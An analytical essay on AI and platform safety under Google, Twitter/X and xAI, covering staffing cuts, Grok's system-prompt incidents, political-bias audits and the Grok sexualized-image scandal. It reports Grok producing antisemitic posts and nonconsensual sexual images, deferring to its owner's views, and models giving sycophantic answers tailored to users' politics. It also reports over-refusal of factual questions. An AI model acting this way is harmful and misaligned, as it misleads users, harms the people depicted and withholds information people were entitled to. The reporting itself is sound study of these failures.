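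### Google's caution before ChatGPT

Google's restraint with chatbots is a serious objection to drawing any line from YouTube to Bard, because nothing in YouTube's pursuit of watch time would have led anyone to expect it. Google did much of the research behind modern chatbots, yet it had not put one into its consumer products when ChatGPT appeared. Employees told Bloomberg that the company had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of adding it to Search. Google's engineers sometimes had so much trouble getting access to the company's best models that they tried out ideas on other firms' models first.

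One reply is that Google was protecting a successful product, as it had at YouTube. Search was profitable and people trusted it, so a chatbot that invented facts could do search more harm than good. Google's treatment of its ethics staff also makes it doubtful that their advice held the chatbots back. The company pushed out the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, in a dispute over fairness research. Two employees said ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary.

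This reply is plausible, but it is suspect because it would have fitted either outcome. Protecting a successful product can explain why Google held back its chatbots, and fear for the same product can explain why it then rushed one out. The reply also leaves out the employees who gave the company's public commitment to ethics as a reason for its slowness. In 2021, a forecaster using YouTube's history might have guessed that Google would override its reviewers once it decided to launch a chatbot, but she could not have known when, because the timing depended on OpenAI.

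## Safety staffing at Twitter after 2022 and at xAI

Google launched Bard over its own reviewers' objections, and Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team shortly after releasing Bing Chat. Musk made much deeper cuts at Twitter after buying it on 27 October 2022. He fired many of its top executives. Within about a month, layoffs and resignations had removed most of the remaining staff, according to *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz et al., 2023).

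For more than a year, outsiders could only estimate how much of Twitter's safety staff had gone. In June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, legally required the company to answer questions about online hate. The regulator published the answers in January 2024, and they remain the best figures on the cuts.

### What Musk cut at Twitter

The company told the regulator that its trust and safety staff had shrunk by 30% worldwide since Musk bought it. That was less than the company-wide cut, so Musk doesn't seem to have singled out safety work. But some roles were cut more deeply. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, Twitter had lost 80% of its trust and safety engineers and 52% of the moderators it employed directly. Public policy staff had fallen by 78%, and none remained in Australia.

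Losing half the moderators means reported posts wait longer for a decision or get less attention. Engineers build and maintain the software that finds abuse, including abuse nobody has reported. The effects of losing them may take longer to appear, because their filters keep running but get worse as spammers and trolls learn to avoid them.

The company's answers also showed that, as of May 2023, Twitter had no automated tool designed to detect pile-ons, in which many accounts attack one person at once. It had not tested whether its recommendation system was spreading hateful posts, and it did not block links to websites dedicated to harmful content. These gaps may have existed before Musk arrived, so the cuts didn't necessarily cause them, but with only a fifth of its safety engineers remaining, Twitter was in a poor position to fix them.

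Public policy staff deal with governments and with groups that face particular kinds of abuse. Twitter said it had worked with many First Nations organizations in Australia over the years, but had not formally engaged with any between losing its local staff and May 2023. It also had no full-time employees anywhere who worked only on hateful conduct, though it said broader teams covered the subject.

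Musk also disbanded the Trust and Safety Council in December 2022. Twitter had set up this group of volunteer advisers in 2016, and its members included human rights leaders and academics, according to The New Daily (2025). The council let outsiders warn the company about a policy before it caused trouble. It didn't moderate content, so closing it can't have slowed the handling of reports.

While it was losing staff, Twitter let banned users return. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety commissioner, called this combination "a bit of a perfect storm". Twitter reinstated 6,103 accounts between 25 November 2022 and 31 May 2023, a figure that eSafety understood to cover Australia alone. Media reports put the worldwide total at more than 62,000. Twitter had suspended 194 of the 6,103 accounts for hateful conduct. It did not monitor any of the reinstated accounts more closely than others.

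Twitter's median response time also rose, by 20% for reports about posts and by 75% for reports about direct messages. The delay in direct messages was more serious because Twitter relied entirely on users' reports to find hate there. These figures are strong evidence that the service got worse, since the company supplied them itself. They don't show how much of the delay came from having fewer staff and how much from having more abuse to deal with.

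### Hate speech and bots after the purchase

In their first study, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues followed 195 users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. The share of hate speech in their tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase. It then fell, but still tended to reach levels above the previous month's peak.

*X under Musk's leadership*, a 2025 follow-up by Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, covered January 2022 to 9 June 2023, which includes all of Musk's time as chief executive. The researchers collected English-language posts from randomly chosen five-minute periods and searched them for slurs. They then used Google's Perspective software to keep only the posts it rated likely to drive people out of a discussion, and to remove sexually explicit ones. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were clearly harmful. The final sample had about 3,000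 hateful posts, which they compared with 4.7 million ordinary ones.

By their estimate, the average number of hateful posts per week rose about 50%, from 2,179 before the purchase to 3,246 after it, while ordinary posts increased by only 8%. A backlash against a Bud Light advertisement featuring a transgender woman produced a large spike in April 2023, but the increase was still 44% with the worst week excluded. Posts with transphobic slurs increased most, by 260%, compared with 42% for racist slurs and roughly 30% for homophobic ones.

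The first study had found a rise of about 100%. Hickey and colleagues attributed most of the difference to an insult about intelligence, which they dropped from the later word list because people often used it without attacking any particular group. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considered the second study's longer period an improvement because social trends are easier to establish over many months than over a few weeks.

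Neither study shows that the staff cuts caused the rise. Hate speech began to increase shortly before Musk took over, before he had dismissed anyone. Users may have expected him to enforce the rules less strictly, as he had said he would. The US midterm elections followed in November, and Twitter was letting suspended users back at about the same time. The researchers couldn't separate these influences because they didn't know what the company had changed internally or when. But the rise lasted until at least May 2023, so trolls celebrating briefly can't explain all of it.

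On 2 December 2022, Musk claimed that "hate speech impressions", the number of times people viewed such posts, were continuing to decline. The company's policy was "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", which meant leaving more hateful posts up but showing them to fewer people. A site could carry 50% more hateful posts while users saw fewer of them, so an increase in posts alone wouldn't disprove his claim.

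The researchers had no figures on views from before the purchase, so they used likes instead. In 2023, when both figures were available, posts with more likes usually had more views. Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70% after the purchase. The paper gives the rise for ordinary posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly averages imply 32%. All three figures are well below 70%. The average hateful post also got slightly more likes than before, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of hiding such posts. Musk did not explain how he measured impressions or what he counted as hate speech. The evidence therefore favors the researchers, though likes are an imperfect measure of what people saw.

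X also relies on Community Notes, which lets users write corrections and attaches some of them to misleading posts. The case for it is that volunteers can check far more posts than a small staff could, and that the company doesn't have to rule on what is true. It is a reasonable answer to false claims but does much less about slurs and threats, because a reader who sees a slur doesn't need a correction and the post stays up.

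Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". To check for progress, Hickey and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that shared the same posts, used identical strings of hashtags or were active at the same times. These accounts were about as active after the purchase as before it. A random sample of accounts looked somewhat more like bots than before, and posts promoting cryptocurrencies, which are often spam, had been declining but began to increase. A shortage of engineers might explain the lack of progress. Dislike of moderation can't, because fighting bots was one of Musk's own priorities.

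### X's promises to Ofcom

In May 2026, after what the UK regulator Ofcom calls "intensive engagement", X promised to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months. It also promised to assess at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Both promises cover only reports submitted through X's form for illegal content in the UK.

These targets allow long delays for some reports. If X received 100 reports and handled 85 of them in six hours each, the other 15 could each take more than five days and X would still meet both targets. The targets also measure only how quickly X reviews reports, so X could meet them even if its moderators wrongly rejected every complaint within an hour.

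X could therefore meet its targets in the first quarter while Ofcom, as it said in October, remained concerned about removals. X appeared faster than earlier in the year, but Ofcom had heard mixed accounts of whether X was keeping its promise to work with outside experts. Ofcom planned to check X's figures against its own tests and to follow its performance for a year. X had become faster under outside pressure, which suggests it could have reviewed reports faster all along. The figures don't show whether it hired more people to do so.

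### xAI's safety team

For most of 2025, xAI's team for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had only two or three members, according to two people cited in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

This figure leaves out X's own safety teams, which belonged to the same group as xAI from March 2025. Two people told The Washington Post that these teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Grok later produced sexualized images of real people on a large scale. Since staff had already seen the danger, a larger team would have helped only if managers had been willing to act on its advice.

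*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) compares the two or three people on xAI's safety team with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. That ratio is not very informative, because testing whether a model can help build a cyberweapon takes much the same work for one million users as for 80 million. Comparing xAI's team with its rivals' teams is fairer, since they test roughly the same kind of model for the same dangers.

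The team may have shrunk further. The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* quotes a former employee who left in early 2026 as saying that "safety is a dead org at xAI". This person said the company had let the safety team go and that its models got little review before release. Another told The Verge that Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model and saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Both spoke anonymously during a wave of departures, which Musk attributed partly to a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution".

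According to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), Musk replied that everyone at the company was responsible for safety. Microsoft gave a similar defense when it eliminated its ethics team. Both defenses are weak because staff who must meet a launch date are poorly placed to delay a release. Twitter had likewise told the Australian regulator that broader teams handled hateful conduct.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

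Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned share sale. Kim had joined xAI in 2024 and was soon promoted to a leading position. He claims he repeatedly complained about the company's failure to prioritize safety, which he said made unlawful acts virtually certain, "from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction". The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

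According to the lawsuit, Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing. Kim says his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. He alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to xAI's leaders. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba led both research and safety at the company until he left in February 2026. If Kim's account is accurate, Ba was in charge of both safety and the work that safety checks would have slowed down.

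No court has tested these claims, and Kim has a stake in them because he is seeking damages and now runs a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. But his account of Musk is hard to dismiss as self-serving, because blaming the famous owner would have been easier. His account conflicts with the former employees' claim that Musk wanted fewer safeguards. Both could be right if Musk wanted tests for weapons and other catastrophic risks but objected to limits on what Grok would say or draw. After all, he founded xAI as what he called a safer alternative to OpenAI.

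### Hiring and Grok 4.7

After the scandal over Grok's images, xAI was trying to hire more safety experts, according to The Independent. In September 2026 it released Grok 4.7 with new safeguards. The company said the model had set records on LatchBio and HackerBench, which test whether a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

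If the scores are accurate, xAI has made progress on the dangers its tiny team was supposed to handle in 2025. But the results are the company's own, and a model that scores well on a fixed set of requests may still comply with a cleverly disguised one. The scores also don't show how many people now work on safety or whether they can stop a release. Neither test covers sexual images or hateful posts, the areas in which Grok had caused the most public trouble.

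### The owner's habits or the company's age?

xAI's youth is a plausible excuse for its small safety team. The company was only two years old in 2025 and trying to catch up with rivals that had started years earlier. OpenAI, the main comparison in the Post's report, dates from 2015. It would be fairer to compare xAI with its rivals when they were two years old, and their teams may have been small then too. Even established companies have neglected this work. YouTube's trust and safety team was still tiny, by a former employee's account, when the site was twelve years old and belonged to one of the richest companies in the world.

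But xAI's youth became a weaker explanation for its small safety team as the company grew. By 2025 xAI had tens of millions of users and had bought X, so it could surely have afforded more than three people to look for catastrophic risks. A young company would also normally add safety staff as its product spread, as YouTube says it eventually did. If the former employee is right, xAI instead let its team go, much as Twitter had cut safety staff three years earlier.

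Musk's control of both companies is therefore the better explanation for 2025, though not a certain one. His preference for very small staffs and his dislike of restrictions on content seem to have carried over from Twitter to xAI. That dislike alone can't explain why so few people were working to stop cyberweapons, since Musk had no free-speech objection to stopping them. At Twitter, too, he had cut nearly every kind of job. Kim's allegations complicate this explanation because they suggest that a deputy, Ba, made some of the decisions at xAI, though Musk had the power to overrule or replace him.

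In January 2024, a reader of the Australian figures could have predicted that xAI would have far fewer safety staff than other leading laboratories at the end of 2025. The Post's account supports that prediction. The reader would have had reason to single out Musk's company, because Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI when it cut its ethics team. There was less reason to predict the strong refusal scores that xAI reported for Grok 4.7, because Twitter under Musk had shown little sign of rebuilding what it cut.

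## Political bias disputes, from content moderation to chatbots

Long before Musk bought Twitter, many American conservatives believed the large platforms were silencing them. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter, YouTube and Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts. Trump sued all three companies that year, accusing them of censorship.

Conservatives complained that moderators unfairly removed their posts and accounts, and that ranking software hid what remained. Counting removals can't settle the complaint about moderators, because one side may break the rules more often. Ranking is easier to test because a company can show some users a ranked feed and others the newest posts first, an experiment Twitter had been running since 2016.

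### Twitter's test of its own ranking

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed, it kept a random 1% of users on the old one. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, a team working for the company, compared these users with a sample of users with the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw tweets by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. A party's amplification is the extra reach it got from ranking, so 0% means no change and 100% means twice the audience.

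In Canada, ranking amplified tweets from the Liberals by 43% and from the Conservatives by 167%. If each party's tweets reached 10% of users of the old feed, the Liberals' tweets would reach about 14% of users of the ranked feed and the Conservatives' about 27%. In Britain, ranking amplified Labour's tweets by 112% and the Conservatives' by 176%. The main right-wing party also gained more than the main left-wing party in the United States, Japan, France and Spain, but in Germany the difference was too small to rule out chance. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

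Yet individual right-wing politicians gained no more on average than left-wing ones. This is possible because a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians in the same party reach the same ten people on the old feed, and ranking brings each of them ten more. Their party reaches 20 people if both gain the same ten, but 30 if they gain different ones.

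The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking, since people on the old feed also saw posts that users of the ranked feed had shared. Huszár and colleagues couldn't explain why the right gained more, though they suggested that parties might use Twitter differently. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that Twitter's ranking suppressed mainstream conservatives in 2020, but they don't show whether its moderators treated conservatives fairly.

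### The Twitter Files and the Trump settlements

In December 2022 Musk gave several journalists access to Twitter's internal messages, and the resulting reports, known as the Twitter Files, were mostly about moderation. The journalists published exchanges in which executives argued over whether the rules justified blocking a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop shortly before the 2020 election. They also described tools that limited how far some accounts' posts spread. The messages supported the complaint that staff had made politically important decisions on thin grounds. But Musk had picked the journalists, and they chose striking cases from an enormous archive, so the files couldn't show whether Twitter treated conservatives worse overall.

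Musk soon intervened in the ranking himself. In February 2023, President Joe Biden's tweet about the Super Bowl got 29 million views, while Musk's got 9 million. Musk flew to Twitter's headquarters to demand changes, and users then saw a flood of his tweets, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide*, citing Platformer. This happened before he had released a chatbot.

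Trump's lawsuits against Meta, X and YouTube ended in payments. Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed to pay $25 million in January 2025, and X agreed to pay about $10 million in February, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *YouTube settles Trump lawsuit for $24.5 million* (2025). YouTube's $24.5 million settlement, made public in a court filing on 29 September, set aside $22 million for Trump to contribute to the Trust for the National Mall, PBS NewsHour reported in *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle lawsuit over Trump's account suspension* (2025). YouTube did not admit liability, according to Kapoor's *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump lawsuit* (2025).

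These payments are poor evidence that the suspensions were unlawful or biased. The YouTube case had been open for more than four years, and all three companies settled only after Trump won the presidency again. The settlements are also weak evidence about Google in particular, because its competitors settled too.

### How a chatbot acquires a slant

A political slant can enter a chatbot's answers at several stages. A model first learns to predict text from huge collections of writing. If people with one outlook wrote more of it, their assumptions will tend to come up more often. Musk blames this stage, writing in July 2025 that the internet held far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense because the right "doesn’t write very much", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).

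Next, people rate the model's answers. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes the usual method, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and raters rank them from best to worst. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second model. If the raters prefer answers that don't take sides on abortion, the chatbot will learn not to take sides, and may do the same on other questions that no rater has seen. Raters also tend to like answers that agree with the user, so a chatbot trained on their rankings may tell conservatives and liberals different things, which researchers call sycophancy.

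The system prompt comes last and is the quickest to change. Developers can also block some questions or filter the replies. Outsiders see only the finished answer, so they usually can't tell which of these steps produced a slant.

### What the audits measured

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave political questionnaires to six models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then repeated many of the questions, adding one sentence about who was asking. Without that sentence, all six models leaned left. On 500 questions that divide American voters, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. On another test, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), Gemini's average moved from −1.31 to +0.50.

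Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less. The models may already have been answering as if to a progressive, since they usually guessed that an unidentified asker was a researcher or pollster. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. So earlier audits that found a left-wing slant may partly have measured how models respond to auditors. The initial slant was still real, but multiple-choice questionnaires poorly represent how people normally talk to chatbots.

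Timoneda used more natural conversations, 7,500 in all. A scripted user revealed an opinion over several messages, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The six systems included Grok 4.3 and Gemma, a model that Google lets others download and run. Asked whether abortion should be legal, Gemma never took a position in 900 answers. Grok declined 85% of the time. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), the answers it did give averaged 0.07 for strongly conservative users. The average for strongly liberal users was 4.05, still slightly on the restrictive side.

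An older version, Grok 3, also accommodated liberals on abortion. Grok 4.3 no longer did, but its average position was almost the same, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed the change.

The result for Grok on abortion rests on only 122 answers that took a position. Two language models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored the answers, though a human coder broadly agreed with them on a sample. Gemma lacks the instructions and filters that Google adds to Gemini, so Gemini might have answered differently. Neither audit covered Copilot. They did test OpenAI models, some of which Copilot uses, but Microsoft adds its own instructions, so those results don't show how Copilot would answer.

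xAI also runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that AI writes. For *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), researchers had a panel of language models judge the political neutrality of both encyclopedias, and even Grok rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. Language models are imperfect judges, but Grok had no obvious reason to favor Wikipedia.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok's answers often contradicted its owner, Elon Musk. They conflicted with his views on immigration and transgender issues, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and some users got answers saying that he spread misinformation. In February 2025 users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

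The xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI’s culture yet". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his claim that the employee hadn't asked anyone for approval and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, so it was apparently live only briefly. Babuschkin promised no new control. He thought the system had worked, because users could read the prompt and catch the problem.

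In tests that April, however, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that xAI might be steering the answers in ways that reading the prompt would not reveal, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a request for openness about those methods.

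On 13 May Musk shared a post claiming that rows of white crosses in South Africa stood for murdered white farmers. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. At about 3:15 the next morning, California time, someone changed Grok's prompt. For a few hours that Wednesday, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported.

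xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, but it named nobody and didn't publish the wording in that statement. It also admitted that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Musk had previously accused South African politicians of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", SpaceDaily noted. Gizmodo suspected that he had made the change himself but acknowledged that it had no proof. An employee trying to please him would explain the facts equally well.

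This time xAI went further and promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had already changed the system prompt on Monday 7 July so that Grok would treat media opinions as biased and not avoid "politically incorrect" views it could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users were complaining of a shift to the right before the worst posts became widely known.

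xAI blamed a different change. At about 11 that night, California time, it updated some code, which it said accidentally brought back old instructions. They described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep its replies engaging. In a thread full of hatred, matching the tone meant adding more. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI apologized, removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt. Like Microsoft's Tay, Grok had taken its tone from hostile users.

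The explanation is plausible and much more detailed than the one in May, but it is incomplete. Somebody at xAI must have written the old instructions, and the company deliberately added similar advice about political correctness to the current prompt that same Monday. The hostility to political correctness was company policy, though an accident may explain the timing and severity of the failure.

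xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, while it was still dealing with the scandal. Users soon noticed that the new model sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. According to xAI, nobody had told it to do so. Asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI had none, and looked up what its maker or Musk thought. This went on for several days, until xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis. The company also promised to keep monitoring the model. If its account is right, a chatbot can defer to its owner even when no one has written an instruction to that effect.

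### Should the May controls have prevented July?

xAI's promise to publish its prompts did help outsiders. Lucas Hansen, of the nonprofit CivAI, could connect Grok's shift to the right with particular lines within about a day. But the instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts had come in through other code, so reading the published prompt would not necessarily have revealed them.

The promised review might have missed them for the same reason. xAI had designed it to stop employees from rewriting the prompt on their own, as in February and May, but the company said the July problem came from an ordinary software update. A reviewer who checked only changes to the prompt would have seen nothing wrong. But the review was meant to control which instructions reached Grok, so a sensible version would have checked the full set after every update. It would also have tested the bot on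 a few abusive threads before release. That test would probably have exposed the fault, since Grok sometimes produced Nazi references unprompted.

The monitoring team is harder to excuse. The update went live at 11 p.m. and lasted 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI said it noticed the bad replies that morning and started investigating immediately, so Grok kept running for at least three hours after the company knew something was wrong. Even if nobody could have prevented the update, a team on duty around the clock should have been able to switch the bot off sooner.

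### Pressure from Washington and Missouri

On 23 July 2025, about two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, Trump signed an order on the political neutrality of AI. At the signing, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gives examples only of progressive bias and doesn't mention Grok. One example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, plainly a reference to Gemini's images.

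The order applies only to government purchases. Federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A company could therefore sell the government a slanted model if it disclosed the slant and the model was truthful.

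The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned Trump's order into contract terms. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, documentation such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor pays for removing the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) explained the requirements in a letter on acquisitions. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

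Testing a model for neutrality will be difficult if its answers depend on who appears to be asking. The guidance suggests comparing answers to pairs of political questions, which can show whether a model treats a conservative request differently from a liberal one. But this method may miss a model that answers the same question differently for conservative and liberal users, as Grok did on abortion.

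Missouri applied a cruder test in July 2025, when its attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He objected to their chatbots' answers when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey said that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last, and that deceptive answers might violate state law. Such a ranking is a matter of judgment, so it's hard to see what the correct answer would be. xAI was not among the four companies listed in JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*.

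Meanwhile, Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, was pursuing complaints that technology companies censored conservatives. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that Bailey was making the opposite complaint, that the companies weren't censoring their chatbots enough. A company would have difficulty satisfying both men, except perhaps by having its chatbot avoid the subject.

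### Refusing to answer and rewriting the instructions

Google has mostly avoided contested subjects. It tries not to show AI Overviews for hard news, and it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people when the pictures caused trouble. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. These refusals were not neutral in effect, because they left Russian speakers with much less information about Putin than English speakers.

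Microsoft's Copilot likewise declined some election questions during the 2024 US campaign, including simple factual ones, and sent users to Bing. Refusing to answer keeps a company from having a partisan answer quoted against it, but Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey still sent Microsoft a letter, even though his office did not list Copilot among the chatbots that had ranked Trump last.

xAI has been more willing to change what its chatbot says. Timoneda notes that the company promised a more neutral Grok in 2023, after an early audit found that it leaned left, and that by 2025 it had moved Grok's answers to the right on a fixed set of questions. This fits Musk's stated aim of offering an alternative to "woke" assistants. The contrast with Google isn't complete, since Grok also declined most of the abortion questions.

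Google's avoidance resembles YouTube's 2019 decision to leave borderline videos up but recommend them less. In both cases Google tried to reduce its part in a controversy without ruling on who was right. But Microsoft made much the same choice with Copilot, and it had no comparable history with a video site or social network. Both companies probably chose this approach because they sell to customers of every political persuasion and have little to gain from offending any of them.

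Musk's platform record is more distinctive because he had demanded changes to Twitter's ranking when he didn't like the results. That gave reason to expect that someone would change his chatbot when its answers embarrassed him. The February instruction protected him from criticism, and the May instruction came a day after Grok had contradicted a post he shared. Both fit that expectation, whether or not he was personally involved. His record would have been a worse guide to the views in Grok's answers, which continued to contradict his own in public.

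## Grok's sexualized images of real people on X

Less than six months after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI caused a larger scandal. In late December 2025, X users noticed that Grok would edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Most of the people in the pictures were women, and some appeared to be children.

Grok has a public account on X. Users can reply to a photograph, mention the account and ask for a change. Grok then posts the altered picture as a public reply. Elon Musk announced the editing feature on 24 December. Users didn't need the original poster's permission, and the poster might never learn of the change, according to Harrison Dupré's *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026).

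People who made sexual deepfakes (realistic but fake pictures or videos of real people) used to have to find a suitable program, upload a photograph and then publish the result somewhere. On X, one short request both made the picture and published it, often under the victim's own post.

Each published picture also showed other users what they could ask for. The analysis firm Copyleaks found that many threads began with a request to show someone in a bathing suit and became more graphic as other people joined in. The firm described "collaboration and competition among users", according to a Rolling Stone article quoted in Balloon Juice's *Late Night Open Thread* (2026). Microsoft's chatbot Tay had attracted the same kind of competition in 2016.

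### xAI's choices before December 2025

xAI had sold Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" that most others refused. It later added a "spicy mode", which Virginia's attorney general says it built to produce nudity. His lawsuit also quotes Grok's published system prompt, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, summarizes these allegations.

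The instruction about "girl" could have had an innocent purpose, because people often use the word for adult women, and a chatbot that always took it to mean a child would refuse many lawful requests. The instruction makes much less sense for a tool that edits photographs. xAI's permissive rules became far more dangerous once Grok could edit strangers' photographs, because sexual fiction or a picture made from a written description need not involve anyone real, but a photograph on a social network usually shows a real person who could be harmed.

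xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December, according to the Virginia suit. There were signs of trouble even before Musk's announcement. Between 20 and 22 December, a growing number of users got Grok to generate scantily clad figures and then make the clothes transparent. Some early users were adult performers advertising themselves, but most of the later pictures showed people who hadn't agreed to them, Rolling Stone reported.

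Musk helped popularize the feature by promoting it to an enormous audience. On 31 December he asked Grok to put him in a bikini and called the result "Perfect". *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days beginning that day, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. Use of the feature had begun to surge two days before his post, so he didn't start the trend.

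### Estimates of the number of images

The most widely quoted figures come from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The center estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images from 29 December to 8 January, including 23,000 "that appear to depict children".

Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the 4.6 million that Grok had produced on X in those 11 days. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. To find children, the researchers used software to flag likely cases, then checked by hand whether the person was clearly under 18. They counted 101 such pictures, about 0.5% of the sample, and scaled both numbers up to the full 4.6 million.

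Because the sample is so large, the sampling error in the 3 million figure is only about 1% in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise, because each picture in the sample represents about 230 on X. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and five wrong judgments about age would change the estimate by more than 1,000. The AI tool also made some mistakes, though it scored 95% on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

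The definition of "sexualized" affects the total more than any of this. It included photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so an ordinary beach scene could count. The researchers didn't see the users' requests or the original photographs, so they couldn't tell how many of the 3 million pictures altered a real photograph, how many lacked the subject's consent, or how many originals were already sexual.

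Vergnolle wrote in December 2026 that users had generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is a stronger claim about children than the center made. The center's figure was an estimate, not a minimum, and relied on how old the people in the images appeared to be. Its researchers tried to avoid viewing CSAM and did not apply any country's legal test to the pictures they counted.

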